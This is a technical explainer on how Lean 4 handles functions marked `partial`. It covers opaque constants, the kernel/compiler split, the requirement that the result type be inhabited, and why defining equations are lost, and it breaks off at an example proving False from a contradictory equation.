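# Partial definitions in Lean 4 and the theorems they block

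## What does a reader need to know about Lean first?

Lean 4 is both a functional programming language and a proof assistant, which is software for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Because programs and theorems share one language, people can prove theorems about the programs they write. A *partial definition* in Lean is a recursive function (one that calls itself) marked with the keyword `partial`. It compiles and runs like any other function, but only its name and type are available in Lean's logic, so people have almost nothing to use in proving what it computes.

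Leonardo de Moura launched Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. According to the introduction to Lean's official manual, the *Lean Language Reference*, the project aims to combine the convenience of automated tools with the trust that comes from a small logical core that other people can implement themselves.

### Proofs as terms

Expressions in Lean are called *terms*, and every term has a type. The number `3` has type `Nat`, the type of natural numbers, and a function from natural numbers to natural numbers has type `Nat → Nat`. Propositions are also types, and their terms are their proofs, so proving `2 + 2 = 4` means constructing a term of that type. A proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Falsehood is the type `False`, which has no terms. In *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026), for instance, disproving a proposition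 p means constructing a term of type `False` from a proof of p.

Checking a proof is therefore the same job as checking the types in a program. *Rtl2lean* (2026), which describes a tool for translating hardware designs into Lean, writes the condition as Γ ⊢ p : P. This means that the term p has type P, given the assumptions, definitions and earlier results in Γ. Lean accepts P as a theorem only if this condition holds. Only the type of p matters, so nobody has to run p.

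### Kernel and compiler

When someone writes a function, Lean's *elaborator* first fills in whatever they left implicit. The definition then goes to both the *kernel*, the small part of Lean that checks every definition and proof, and the *compiler*, which turns definitions into code that runs (Lean Language Reference, *Elaboration and Compilation*).

The kernel and the compiler receive different versions of a recursive function. The kernel's language has no recursive definitions, so the elaborator has to rebuild the function from *recursors*, operations that come with each data type and work through a value of that type piece by piece until nothing is left. The compiler receives the function with its recursion intact. Kyle Miller, answering a question from Leach-Krouse (2024) on the Lean community's chat, said that for the compiler's purposes this rebuilding is just the termination check.

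Part of the reason for the split is performance, because a function rebuilt from recursors may differ from the one the programmer wrote in the order it evaluates things and in how much computation it needs. Another reason, according to the manual, is that the split lets the compiler handle partial functions, whose bodies the kernel never uses.

*Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checkers, explains that believing a theorem about a program requires trusting the kernel but not the compiler. Believing that the compiled program behaves as the theorem states also requires trusting the compiler and any replacement code that a programmer has told it to use.

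The kernel is a C++ program small enough for outsiders to reimplement. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a version written in Lean that can check all of Mathlib, the main library of formalised mathematics, and runs 20 to 50 percent slower than the original. The Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026), describe fixes for three bugs, two in the kernel and one in the runtime underneath it, that allowed a specially built input to prove `False`. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found them using the company's internal models. None involves `partial`, whose effect on proofs is intentional.

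### Unfolding and `rfl`

This function doubles a natural number:

```lean
def double : Nat → Nat
  | 0     => 0
  | n + 1 => double n + 2
```

The second line gives the result for zero, and the third gives it for any number of the form n + 1. `double` is a *total function*, meaning Lean has accepted that it gives a result for every input.

To *unfold* a name is to replace it by the value that its definition gave it (the Lean Language Reference's *Definitions* uses the logicians' term, δ-reduction). By unfolding `double` and following its clauses, the kernel can work out that

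double 3 = double 2 + 2 = (double 1 + 2) + 2 = ((double 0 + 2) + 2) + 2 = 6.

That is enough to prove the following two theorems, each with a single word:

```lean
theorem double_three : double 3 = 6 := rfl

theorem double_succ (n : Nat) :
    double (n + 1) = double n + 2 := rfl
```

`rfl`, short for reflexivity, strictly proves only statements of the form `a = a`. The kernel accepts it for `double 3 = 6` because both sides compute to the same number. `double_succ` has no specific number to compute with, but unfolding `double` once turns the left side into the right. That theorem is one clause of the *defining equation* of `double`, which states that the function applied to its arguments equals its body.

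Many true equations cannot be proved by `rfl`. In an example from Vaishnav (2025), `n + 1 = Nat.succ n` holds by reflexivity (`Nat.succ n` is the successor of `n`), but `1 + n = Nat.succ n` is provable only by other means. Addition in Lean recurses on its second argument, so the computation gets stuck when that argument is a variable. The usual remedy is induction.

We can prove by induction that `double n = 2 * n` for every n. At zero both sides are 0. For n + 1, the defining equation turns `double (n + 1)` into `double n + 2`, and the induction hypothesis turns that into `2 * n + 2`, which equals `2 * (n + 1)`. Without the defining equation the proof fails, because nothing connects `double (n + 1)` to `double n`. For functions with more complicated recursion, `rfl` may not prove the defining equation. The elaborator then proves it by other means and stores it as a theorem, which users can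 cite in the same way.

### Definitions, theorems, axioms and opaque constants

Lean calls any name in its global environment a *constant*, including the name of a function. Four kinds of constant matter for partial functions:

| Kind | What the kernel checks | Can the kernel unfold it? | Can it introduce a contradiction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | a type, and a value of that type | yes | no |
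| Theorem | a proposition, and a proof of it | no | no |
| Axiom | a type only | no, it has no value | yes |
| Opaque constant | a type, and a value of that type | no | no |

The differences are smaller than they look in the table. In Carneiro's formal description of the environment, adding an axiom c of type α records only that c has type α. Adding an opaque constant records the same thing, but only after a check that the supplied value e has type α. Adding a definition involves the same check and also records the equation c ≡ e. Unfolding c means using that equation, so an opaque constant is in effect a definition that can't be unfolded.

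The kernel has no reason to unfold a theorem into its proof, because Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. According to Lean's API documentation, only definitions have a value for the purposes of reduction and type checking.

Axioms are dangerous because Lean accepts them without proof. It will accept `axiom oops : False`, for example, and every proposition follows from `oops`. The placeholder `sorry`, which people write where a proof is still missing, relies on an axiom called `sorryAx`, which can prove anything, according to Lean's documentation. Lean therefore tracks the axioms each theorem depends on, and the command `#print axioms` lists them.

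An opaque constant cannot introduce a contradiction, because declaring one requires a value of its type. If someone derived `False` using the constant, replacing its name with that value throughout would give a derivation of `False` that doesn't mention the constant, so the contradiction must have been there already.

Opacity also applies only to the kernel. In Zhang's thread *What is `opaque`?* (2022), Wojciech Nawrocki wrote that opaque constants "evaluate just fine in the interpreter". For example, Lean's floating-point type, `Float`, was opaque and had no logical content until August 2026. A program could add 0.1 to 0.2 and find that the result was not exactly 0.3, but the kernel had no rules for computing the sum, so `rfl` could not prove `0.1 + 0.2 != 0.3`. The developers then rebuilt the type on top of a logical model of floating-point arithmetic. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean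 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists this inequality as one that `rfl` now proves, and says that compiled code is unaffected.

### Why unrestricted recursion would break the logic

In most programming languages a function may call itself however it likes, and the worst outcome is a program that hangs. In Lean the consequences would be much worse. Consider a function from `Unit`, a type with exactly one value, written `()`, to `Empty`, a type with none:

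```lean
def loop (u : Unit) : Empty := loop u

theorem anything (P : Prop) : P := (loop ()).elim
```

Lean rejects the definition of `loop`, but if it were accepted, any proposition could be proved. `loop` takes a `Unit` and returns an `Empty`, so its body, `loop u`, has the right type. `loop ()` would then be a term of `Empty`, a type that has no values. The `.elim` in the next line is a case analysis on that term. Since there are no cases to cover, the result can have any type, so it can be a proof of any proposition P. In an ordinary program, `loop` never returns, so the impossible value never appears. But a proof doesn't have to be run to be accepted, so the one built from `loop ()` would count even though `loop` never returns.

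If a theorem could cite itself in its own proof, `theorem shortcut : False := shortcut` would be a complete proof of falsehood. The Lean Language Reference's *Recursive Definitions* describes this kind of recursion as "proposition P is true because proposition P is true".

A recursive definition can lead to a contradiction even when its result type has values. For example, a function with the body `f n = f n + 1` returns a natural number. If the kernel took this equation as a fact, subtracting `f n` from both sides would give 0 = 1. A safe treatment of arbitrary recursive functions therefore has to guard against both result types with no values and equations with no solution.

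Lean normally accepts a recursive function only with evidence that it terminates. The evidence is usually *structural recursion*, where every recursive call is on a smaller piece of the argument, as in `double`, or *well-founded recursion*, where some measure decreases at every call.

### Programs that nobody means to verify

Supplying that evidence can be a nuisance even when termination is obvious. The Lean Language Reference gives the example of a function that lists the numbers below n by counting down to zero. If the function uses the Boolean test `n == 0`, it fails because Lean's automation cannot prove that n − 1 is less than n. If it uses `n = 0`, which states the same condition as a proposition, Lean finds the termination proof unaided. The problem is larger in a parser for nested expressions, where a programmer may know that each call consumes some of the input but still have to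 prove it across dozens of functions that call one another.

For other programs no such evidence exists. This one repeats each line that it reads, until someone stops it:

```lean
partial def echo (input : IO.FS.Stream) : IO Unit := do
  let line ← input.getLine
  IO.print line
  echo input
```

Servers and interactive tools have loops like this on purpose. Carneiro ran into a less deliberate case while writing his checker. Lean's type theory permits contrived terms on which checking never finishes, so the checker's main functions have no decreasing measure. He would have had to mark them `partial` if he had written them in the obvious way, but he ruled that out because he wanted to prove the checker correct.

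Most programmers don't aim to verify most of their code. The Lean Language Reference notes that Lean is primarily implemented in Lean, including the language server, the build tool and the tactics that search for proofs. There is little reason to verify a tactic, since the kernel checks any proof it produces and a bug in the tactic therefore doesn't endanger the logic. Paulino says in *Lean 4 Metaprogramming* that people who write functions to traverse Lean expressions don't care to prove that the traversal is well founded, so they use `partial`. With `partial` before its definition, `echo` compiles without a proof that it terminates.

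## What does Lean do with a function marked partial?

The Lean Language Reference illustrates `partial` with a function that finds the next prime after a given number. A shortened version looks like this:

```lean
def isPrime (n : Nat) : Bool :=
  (List.range n).all fun d => d < 2 || n % d != 0

partial def nextPrime (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  if isPrime (n + 1) then n + 1 else nextPrime (n + 1)
```

`isPrime` checks that no number from 2 to n − 1 divides n. `nextPrime` adds one to its argument, tests the result and calls itself if the test fails. Given 7, it rejects 8, 9 and 10 and returns 11. (As in the manual's version, `isPrime` wrongly accepts 0 and 1, so `nextPrime 0` returns 1.)

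`nextPrime` always terminates because there are infinitely many primes, but Lean can't prove this automatically. The argument grows at every call, so structural recursion doesn't work. The distance to the next prime decreases at every call, but using it as a termination measure requires a proof that a next prime exists. The manual avoids this proof by marking the function `partial`.

### Type checking the body

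Lean first treats `nextPrime` like any other recursive function. The elaborator translates the body into the kernel's language but leaves the recursive call on the last line as it is. The manual's term for the result is a *pre-definition*. With `double`, the elaborator would then look for a shrinking argument or a decreasing measure and rebuild the function from recursors. Lean doesn't attempt this with a partial function, even where it would succeed, so marking `double` as `partial` would make it opaque too.

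The kernel then checks the pre-definition. It confirms that `Nat → Nat` is a well-formed type and a function type, and it demands evidence that the result type, `Nat`, has at least one value. It also has to check the body, which mentions a function that doesn't exist yet. To get around this, the kernel assumes that `nextPrime` already has the type in its header, and checks the body under that assumption:

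Γ, nextPrime : Nat → Nat ⊢ body : Nat → Nat

`nextPrime (n + 1)` applies a function of type `Nat → Nat` to a natural number, so it is a natural number. The other branch of the `if` is `n + 1`, also a natural number, so the body has the right type. Other functional languages check recursive functions in the same way. If two partial functions call each other, the kernel needs both types before it can check either body. In the discussion under de Medeiros (2025), *Generated definition can #reduce but not #eval*, Kyle Miller noted that the kernel rejects such functions unless it receives the whole set at once.

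Lean still type-checks a function marked `partial`. If one branch of `nextPrime` returned a string, Lean would reject the definition with or without the keyword. But the check can't detect an infinite loop. `partial def f (n : Nat) : Nat := f n` passes, because `f n` has type `Nat` if `f` has type `Nat → Nat`.

After the check, the kernel discards the body and keeps only an opaque constant, `nextPrime`, of type `Nat → Nat`. An opaque constant needs some value of its type, and the body can't be that value because it refers to `nextPrime` itself. Lean therefore supplies an arbitrary function of that type, which could be the one that returns 0 for every input.

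The kernel never unfolds `nextPrime` to this stand-in, which may behave nothing like the real function. For example, the body returns 11 for `nextPrime 10`, while the constant zero function returns 0. Gallicchio (2022), in *how to tell if defs rely on partial defs*, tried to derive `False` from an infinite loop by unfolding it. Mario Carneiro replied that the attempt assumed a partial definition satisfies its defining equation, which is generally false.

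### The code that runs

The compiler still needs the body that the kernel discarded. According to Lean's notes on the changes from Lean 3, Lean generates an opaque constant and an auxiliary definition that implements it. The auxiliary definition contains the original recursion and is marked `unsafe`, the keyword for code that Lean keeps out of its logic. Unsafe code can recurse freely, treat a value of one type as if it belonged to another, and read memory addresses, but no theorem may refer to it.

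Programmers can produce much the same arrangement by hand. Horațiu Cheval wrote it out for a different function when answering Hamelin (2023) in *Unfold partial function*. For `nextPrime` it looks like this:

```lean
unsafe def nextPrimeUnsafe (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  if isPrime (n + 1) then n + 1 else nextPrimeUnsafe (n + 1)

@[implemented_by nextPrimeUnsafe]
opaque nextPrime (n : Nat) : Nat
```

The attribute `implemented_by` tells the compiler to replace one constant with another in compiled code. A theorem about `nextPrime` refers to the second declaration, but a program that calls `nextPrime` runs the first. The handwritten version allows more than `partial` does, because an `unsafe` function can use any unsafe feature, while the body of a partial function gets only unrestricted recursion.

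In newer versions of Lean, the compiler finds the auxiliary definition by its name. In de Medeiros's thread, Miller explained that for a recursive function `f`, the compiler uses a separate declaration, `f._unsafe_rec`, which the kernel has also checked. According to Lean's API documentation, the code generator tries `f._unsafe_rec` before `f`.

Total recursive functions also have such a copy, so the compiler handles `double` and `nextPrime` in much the same way. In the logic, the plain name `double` refers to a definition with a defining equation, while `nextPrime` refers to an opaque constant.

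The developers chose this design because it was simple and fast. They were writing Lean 4 in Lean and needed general recursion before they had built the tactic framework or support for well-founded recursion. They also wanted partial functions to run as efficiently as functions in established languages such as OCaml.

### What Lean reports about `nextPrime`

Three commands show the two sides of a partial function:

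```lean
#print nextPrime       -- opaque nextPrime : Nat → Nat
#eval nextPrime 7      -- 11
#reduce nextPrime 7    -- nextPrime 7
```

For a partial function, `#print` displays the name and type, which are all that Lean's logic contains. `#eval` compiles an expression and runs it, and the Lean Language Reference's *Interacting with Lean* states that it executes partial functions. However, `#eval` will not run anything that depends on `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof, because compiled code may rely on that proof. For example, code that relies on a proof that an array index is in bounds can crash without it.

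`#reduce` simplifies an expression using the computation rules available in proofs. No rule applies to an opaque constant, so `#reduce` returns the call unchanged.

Proof tactics get stuck in the same place. Hamelin wanted to prove that this function returns 3 when given 3:

```lean
partial def partial_fun : Nat → Nat
  | 2 => partial_fun 2
  | x => x
```

The tactics `unfold` and `delta`, which replace a name with its definition, both failed. Hamelin guessed that `unfold` kept trying to unfold the function and might never stop. Cheval said there was no definition to unfold.

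In a reply to Reddy (2024) in *Usage of partial functions in total function*, Henrik Böving pointed out that the kernel can compute with variables that have no value yet. For example, it can tell that `fun x => x + 2 + 3` and `fun x => x + 5` are the same function. Compiled code can't do that, but it runs much faster and can execute partial functions.

### How `partial` compares with similar keywords

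| Declaration | Can it run? | Can the kernel unfold it in a proof? | Must callers carry the same mark? | Can it cause inconsistency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `partial def` (recursive) | yes | no | no | no |
| `unsafe def` | yes | no, theorems can't mention it | yes | no |
| `opaque` | yes | no | no | no |
| `axiom` | no | no, it has no value | no, but `#print axioms` lists it | yes |
| `@[irreducible] def` | yes | yes | no | no |

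`unsafe` can't cause inconsistency, even though Lean accepts `unsafe def unsound : False := unsound`, a circular proof of falsehood. Any definition that uses `unsound` directly must also be `unsafe`, and Lean doesn't allow unsafe theorems, so no theorem can use the false proof. Lean doesn't restrict axioms this way, so they can cause inconsistency, but not all do. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Axioms*, Lean comes with three axioms, which are consistent.

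`@[irreducible]` can stop `rfl` from working, as opacity can, but it restricts only the elaborator, and the kernel still has the definition. In an example from the Lean Language Reference, `tally` is an irreducible name for addition on natural numbers, and `rfl` fails to prove `tally x y = x + y`. The user can still prove the equation by giving `tally` to the simplifier explicitly or by wrapping `rfl` in `with_unfolding_all`. Neither method helps with a partial function, because the logic has no equation for them to use.

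### Why callers need no mark

The manual also defines a function that calls `nextPrime`:

```lean
def answerUser (n : Nat) : String :=
  s!"The next prime is {nextPrime n}"
```

`answerUser` returns only if `nextPrime` does, yet it is an ordinary `def`. It isn't recursive itself, so Lean asks for no evidence of termination.

A function that calls a `partial` function does not have to be marked `partial` itself, though newcomers often expect that it does. Rossel (2021), in *Understanding partial*, thought the caller would need the mark too. Inoue (2024), in *functions that call partial functions not have to be partial*, asked why `partial` differs from `unsafe` in this respect.

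The omission is deliberate. Carneiro told Gallicchio in 2022 that partial definitions are "intentionally not viral", and that opaque definitions can't be used to prove anything that wasn't already provable. If `nextPrime` doesn't endanger the logic, neither does `answerUser`, so marking `answerUser` would protect nothing. In *linter for partial functions*, Mac Malone made the related point to Januel (2023) that Lean checks termination to keep the logic sound, so it doesn't need to reject a function that is sound on other grounds.

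A spreading mark would also have costs. Böving gave this example in the same discussion, where `partialFoo` is some partial function:

```lean
def foo (x : Nat) : Nat :=
  if x = 0 then partialFoo x else 2 * x
```

At present anyone can prove that `foo x = 2 * x` whenever x isn't zero. If `foo` had to be `partial` too, it would become opaque and the theorem could no longer be proved, even though it doesn't depend on the partial call. Böving also expected the mark to split Lean's libraries in two, since mathematicians would only want functions without it. Miller added that an obvious implementation would mark every function that calls C++ code, including the printing function `IO.println`, though Miller didn't find that particular result shocking.

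Januel wanted a function's signature to show whether the function might run forever, just as Lean's types already show whether it performs input and output. Programmers could still vouch for a function after checking it by hand, much as a safe Rust function can contain an unsafe block. Januel's request is reasonable for a programming language, and the soundness argument doesn't address it. Böving agreed that an optional check would be useful, and Carneiro posted a first version of one.

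Even so, a compulsory mark would not reliably show whether a function terminates. A marked function might still terminate, as `nextPrime` does. Böving told Inoue that people can build their own version of `partial` from `unsafe`, `opaque` and `implemented_by`, so an unmarked function might run forever. Eric Wieser questioned whether termination is the right property to track, since in practice a program needs to finish in a reasonable time.

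Under the current rule, an unmarked `def` is total in the logic, but whether the compiled function returns depends on everything it calls.

### The meaning of the word "partial"

In the reply to Inoue, Carneiro described `partial` as a special variant of `opaque` for compiling general recursive functions, and called the name "a bit of a misnomer". The keyword doesn't have its usual mathematical meaning, in which a partial function may be undefined for some inputs.

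`nextPrime` has a result for every input, but Hamelin's `partial_fun` runs forever when given 2. In Lean's logic, `partial_fun` still has type `Nat → Nat`, and every function of that type gives a natural number for every natural number. The kernel therefore treats `partial_fun 2` as a natural number, although nobody can prove which one it is.

### When Lean ignores the keyword

`partial` has had no effect on definitions that aren't recursive. In June 2024 Inoue tried `partial def foo : Nat := 123` and found that `#reduce foo` gave 123, whereas an `opaque` definition of a string didn't reduce. Carneiro concluded that Lean seems to ignore the keyword when there is no recursion, and said this "muddies the mental model a bit". Inoue suggested making it an error to mark such definitions `partial`, and Damiano Testa proposed a linter (a tool that warns about questionable code) for unused `partial`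 marks. In January 2025 Bradley reported the same behaviour in *Why can't we reason about general recursion*, where `rfl` proved `x = 3` after `partial def x := 3`.

This may no longer hold. According to the manual for Lean 4.34.0-rc2, `partial` may only be applied to function definitions. Taken literally, that would rule out both examples, since neither `foo` nor `x` is a function. Lean probably handles non-recursive definitions first, as ordinary ones, and applies the rules for `partial` only to the rest. If so, the exception still exists, but the last report of it is Bradley's. Users can check their version with `#print foo`. If it shows a `def` with the value 123, Lean has ignored the keyword.

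The exception can affect real programs, because programmers often put the recursion in a helper function:

```lean
partial def findPrime (n : Nat) : Nat := go (n + 1)
where
  go (k : Nat) : Nat := if isPrime k then k else go (k + 1)
```

According to the Lean Language Reference, Lean lifts `go` into its own definition, then determines which functions recurse and processes them separately. Here only `go` calls itself. If Lean ignores `partial` on the outer function, `findPrime` is an ordinary definition and only `go` is opaque, so `#reduce findPrime 7` should stop at `findPrime.go 8`.

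## Why must the function's result type have at least one value?

Lean accepts a partial function only if it can find evidence that the result type is *inhabited*, meaning that the type has at least one value. `nextPrime` passes this test because it returns a natural number. Programmers mostly notice the test with types they define themselves, because Lean comes with the evidence for numbers, strings and lists.

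### `Inhabited` and `Nonempty`

The evidence takes the form of a *type class instance*. A type class is an interface that programmers can implement for many types, and an instance is the implementation for one of them. Lean searches for instances of two classes:

```lean
class Inhabited (α : Sort u) where
  default : α

class inductive Nonempty (α : Sort u) : Prop where
  | intro (val : α) : Nonempty α
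```

An `Inhabited` instance specifies a particular value, `default`. Ordinary programs also use it. The Lean Language Reference's *Basic Classes* gives the example of `Array.get!`, which looks up an array element. If the index is out of range, `Array.get!` reports an error and returns `default`, because it has to return something.

`Nonempty α` is a proposition, so a proof of it shows that α has a value without specifying which one. The axiom `Classical.choice` turns that proof into a value that can appear in theorems but that programs can't compute. This is enough for a partial function because its stand-in value never runs.

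Lean can also combine instances. Lean's *Instance Synthesis* traces a search for an instance of `Nonempty (Nat ⊕ Empty)`. Values of `Nat ⊕ Empty` come from either `Nat` or `Empty`, and Lean finds the number 0 in `Nat`.

The kernel needs a value of the whole function type, but a value of the result type is enough to construct one. If `b` has type B, then `fun _ => b`, which ignores its argument, has type A → B.

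### Why a value makes the constant safe

An opaque constant can't introduce a contradiction, because a value of its type could replace it in any proof. The same replacement shows that a partial function adds no new theorems about anything else. Suppose that someone uses a partial function `c`, of type T, to prove a proposition P that doesn't mention it:

Γ, c : T ⊢ p : P

If e is some value of T, putting e in place of `c` gives another proof of P:

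Γ ⊢ p[e/c] : P

The new proof doesn't use `c`, so P was provable before anyone defined the function. Kyle Miller explained informally in *failed to compile* (JJ, 2025) that a call to a partial function is evidence that its result type has a value, and that Lean requires a proof of this beforehand so that the evidence "is not new information".

The argument fails if there is no e. Aaron Liu gave this example to Kitsune-Violet (2025), in *Lean cannot prove `partial def` inhabitable*:

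```lean
partial def notgood (n : Nat) : Empty := notgood (n + 1)
```

The body of `notgood` passes the type check, but no function of type `Nat → Empty` exists, since applying it to 0 would produce a value of `Empty`. Accepting `notgood` would make every proposition provable, just as accepting `loop` would have. Lean rejects the definition, reporting that it "could not prove that the type" `Nat → Empty` "is nonempty".

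Kitsune-Violet objected that in a language with unrestricted recursion, `Nat → Empty` has a value called *bottom*, which represents a computation that never finishes. That is a standard way to describe such languages, but Lean's logic has no bottom. The result type of an `unsafe` function can be empty, because no theorem can mention the function.

Kitsune-Violet then asked whether it would be enough to show that nobody can disprove the type, by giving a function of type `(MyType → Empty) → Empty`. Liu confirmed that classical logic turns such a function into a proof of `Nonempty MyType`. A programmer can therefore meet Lean's requirement by proving that the type isn't empty, without giving a specific value.

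### Why the body doesn't count as evidence

JJ had written an evaluator for a small programming language and couldn't see why Lean doubted that its result type, `Value`, had values. All but one of the branches returned a newly built `Value`. Liu replied with a function that builds something at every step and is still unsound:

```lean
inductive InfiniteList (α : Type) where
  | cons (x : α) (xs : InfiniteList α)

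partial def natsFrom (n : Nat) : InfiniteList Nat :=
  .cons n (natsFrom (n + 1))
```

The only way to make an `InfiniteList` is to add an element to an existing one. Lean's inductive types contain only what can be built up from smaller pieces, and `InfiniteList` has no starting piece, so the type is empty. This can be proved by a one-line induction, since a list can't exist if its tail can't.

JJ's evaluator differs from `natsFrom` in having branches that don't call the evaluator again. Even a branch like that isn't conclusive:

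```lean
partial def stuck (n : Nat) : Empty :=
  if h : n < 0 then (Nat.not_lt_zero n h).elim else stuck (n + 1)
```

The first branch has type `Empty` and makes no recursive call, but it relies on `h`, a proof that n is less than 0, which is impossible for a natural number. Lean would have to check a branch's assumptions before using it as evidence that the result type has a value. Instead, it ignores the body and looks for an instance showing that the type has one. Johannes Tantow fixed JJ's evaluator by declaring such an instance for `Value`, with a variable numbered 0 as the default.

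### A type with values but no instance

The simplest failure involves a type that plainly has values. Goens (2022), in *partial recursive def*, reduced a larger program to a short example. With some names changed, it looks like this:

```lean
inductive Foo where
  | leaf
  | wrap (inner : Foo)

inductive Bar where
  | tip
  | grow (rest : Bar)

partial def footobar (x : Foo) : Bar :=
  match x with
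  | .leaf       => .tip
  | .wrap inner => footobar inner
```

Lean rejected `footobar` because nobody had declared an instance for `Bar`, even though `tip` is a value of that type. (Lean accepts this small version without `partial`, because each call is on a smaller piece of the argument, but termination was harder to prove in the original program.) The error at the time said that Lean had "failed to show that type is inhabited and non empty". Either wording means only that Lean's search for an instance failed. Adding a line that declares the instance fixes `footobar`, but `notgood` produces the same kind of error and can't be fixed.

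For `footobar`, Henrik Böving's repair was to add `deriving Inhabited` to the definition of `Bar`, which makes Lean write the instance itself. If the type is already defined elsewhere, a separate command does the same job, as The Lean Language Reference's *Deriving Instances* explains:

```lean
deriving instance Inhabited for Bar
```

Lean can also derive `Nonempty`. That may be the better choice when the type has no natural default, because an `Inhabited` instance added just to make a `partial` definition compile also determines what `Array.get!` returns for a bad index.

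### Evidence from the function's parameters

Generic functions are harder, because their result type may depend on a type that the caller chooses. Gallicchio (2023), in *when args argue inhabited*, wanted to define a function like this one:

```lean
partial def foldl [Monad m] [Alternative m]
    (base : γ) (step : γ → m γ) : m γ :=
  (do let next ← step base; foldl next step) <|> pure base
```

`foldl` applies `step` repeatedly until a step fails, then returns the last value. Here `m` is a *monad*, a kind of computation that can return values of any type, and `pure base` is the computation that just returns `base`. The type γ might be empty, but every call to `foldl` must supply a `base`, so `pure base` is always available as a value of the result type. In April 2023, Lean didn't make this inference and rejected the function.

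Gabriel Ebner suggested an instance built from `failure`, a computation that `Alternative` provides for every result type. Gallicchio instead wrote out the entire function type and declared an instance for it. This worked, but it didn't work reliably. In December 2024, nrs (2024) tried it in *Failed to compile partial definition* for a function that builds trees, and Lean still gave the error. Matt Diamond advised adding the assumption `[Nonempty (WType F)]`, where `WType F` is the type of tree the function returns. Lean then accepted the function, and its callers have to supply evidence that `WType F` is nonempty.

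The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.14.0* (2024) lists a clearer error message and two extensions to the search, all released on 2 December 2024. One extension lets Lean unfold a type's name during the search, so a type defined as another name for `Nat` can use the instance for `Nat`. The other turns the function's parameters into local `Inhabited` instances. Since `base` shows that γ has a value, Lean should now be able to infer that `m γ` has one and accept `foldl` unaided.

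Using parameters this way is sound even if γ is empty. For example, `partial def f (x : α) : α := f x` is harmless for every type α, because the function that returns its argument already has type α → α. If α is empty, nobody can call `f`.

### The parser that seemed to supply its own value

Kitsune-Violet's function failed in September 2025, after these changes. It takes two parsers, and with the parameters renamed its header is:

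```lean
partial def leastUntil [Monad m]
    (item : Parser t e m a) (stop : Parser t e' m b) :
    Parser t e' m (List a × b)
```

The last argument of `Parser` is the parser's result type. `leastUntil` tries `stop` first and, if that fails, reads one `item` and tries again. It returns the list of items together with the result of `stop`. Kitsune-Violet thought the function's body already provided a value of the type, and was further puzzled that Lean accepted a similar function, `Parser.most`, which returns only the list.

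Liu traced the difference to the result types. A monad can turn any value into a computation that returns it, so `Parser t e' m (List a)` has a value if `List a` does, and `List a` always contains the empty list. For `leastUntil`, the same argument requires a value of `List a × b`, and therefore a value of `b`, which can be any type. The parameter `stop` doesn't provide one, because it is only a parser that may return a `b` when it runs.

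Liu recommended writing an `Inhabited` instance for parsers, with assumptions if necessary. An obvious default would be a parser that always fails, but it needs an error value to fail with, and Kitsune-Violet didn't want to assume that the error type had one. Kitsune-Violet also worried that any such assumption would spread to every caller.

A workaround that Adam Topaz had given Gallicchio in 2023 should avoid both problems. The recursive function assumes the instance, and a wrapper supplies it:

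```lean
partial def leastUntilAux [Monad m]
    [Inhabited (Parser t e' m (List a × b))]
    (item : Parser t e m a) (stop : Parser t e' m b) :
    Parser t e' m (List a × b) :=
  ...  -- the original body, now calling leastUntilAux

def leastUntil [Monad m]
    (item : Parser t e m a) (stop : Parser t e' m b) :
    Parser t e' m (List a × b) :=
  let _ : Inhabited (Parser t e' m (List a × b)) :=
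    ⟨stop <&> fun y => ([], y)⟩
  leastUntilAux item stop
```

The value in angle brackets is the parser that runs `stop` once and pairs its result with an empty list. It comes from the first line of Kitsune-Violet's original body, so Kitsune-Violet was right that the body contained a suitable value, but Lean needs to receive it separately from the recursion.

### Inner functions

An instance on the outer function doesn't necessarily reach a recursive helper inside it. Ayhon (2025), in *let rec in partial definition does not inherit Inhabited α*, found that Lean rejects this:

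```lean
partial def foo {α} [Inhabited α] :=
  let rec go : α := go
  go
```

When Lean lifts `go` into its own definition, it adds parameters for the surrounding variables where necessary, according to The Lean Language Reference. `go` mentions α but not the instance, so its lifted type is `{α : Sort u_1} → α`. A function of that type would have to return a value of every type, including `Empty`, so Lean is right to reject it. Repeating `[Inhabited α]` in the header of `go` fixes the error.

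Dorais (*Bug with partial def*, 2023) spent hours on the same problem before accidentally discovering that mentioning the instance again inside the loop made the error go away. Mac Malone thought the instance was left out by design.

### What the constant stands for

Once Lean accepts `footobar`, the name denotes some function from `Foo` to `Bar`, but the logic doesn't determine which. Nobody can prove `footobar x = default`, even if Lean's stand-in is the function that always returns `default`. Declaring `grow tip` as the default instead of `tip` would leave the compiled `footobar` unchanged. JJ couldn't find any place where the evaluator needed a default `Value` because only the logic needs one.

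For the same reason, passing the test is not evidence that a function works. An endless loop on natural numbers passes, and so would a version of `nextPrime` that skipped every second candidate. Even if the result type includes a specification, as in `{ m : Nat // m = 1 }`, the type of natural numbers equal to 1, an endless loop will still pass once someone shows that the type has a value.

Even the fact that two calls return the same value can be out of reach. von Raumer (2025), in *underdefined computable definitions*, wanted a definition that a program could run but about which nobody could prove anything. Miller suggested an opaque constant with a parameter:

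```lean
opaque divZero (n : Nat) : Nat

def safeDiv (n d : Nat) : Nat :=
  if d = 0 then divZero n else n / d
```

`rfl` can't prove `safeDiv 2 0 = safeDiv 3 0`, because `divZero 2` and `divZero 3` might be different numbers, but Dorais pointed out that `native_decide` can. This tactic runs the compiled code and accepts the result, so it treats the computed value as equal to the logical one, although the kernel has no rule connecting them.

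## Which theorems about a partial function are lost, and which survive?

A proof about a recursive function usually starts from its defining equation, as the proof of `double n = 2 * n` did. Before Lean accepts a partial function, it checks the type of the body and looks for evidence that the result type has a value. Some functions pass both checks but have contradictory defining equations, so it isn't safe to add the defining equation of every partial function to the logic.

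### A contradiction from one line of code

Kyle Miller gave Bradley an example in January 2025. Slightly rewritten, with `!` for Boolean negation, it looks like this:

```lean
partial def bad (b : Bool) : Bool := !bad b
```

`Bool` has the values `true` and `false`, so Lean accepts the definition. A call to `bad` never returns, because the program would need the value of `bad b` in order to compute `bad b`. To show what would happen if the logic included the equation, Miller declared the function and its equation as axioms and proved `False`:

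```lean
axiom bad : Bool → Bool
axiom bad_eq (b : Bool) : bad b = !bad b

example : False := by
  have h := bad_eq true
  revert h
  cases bad true <;> simp
```

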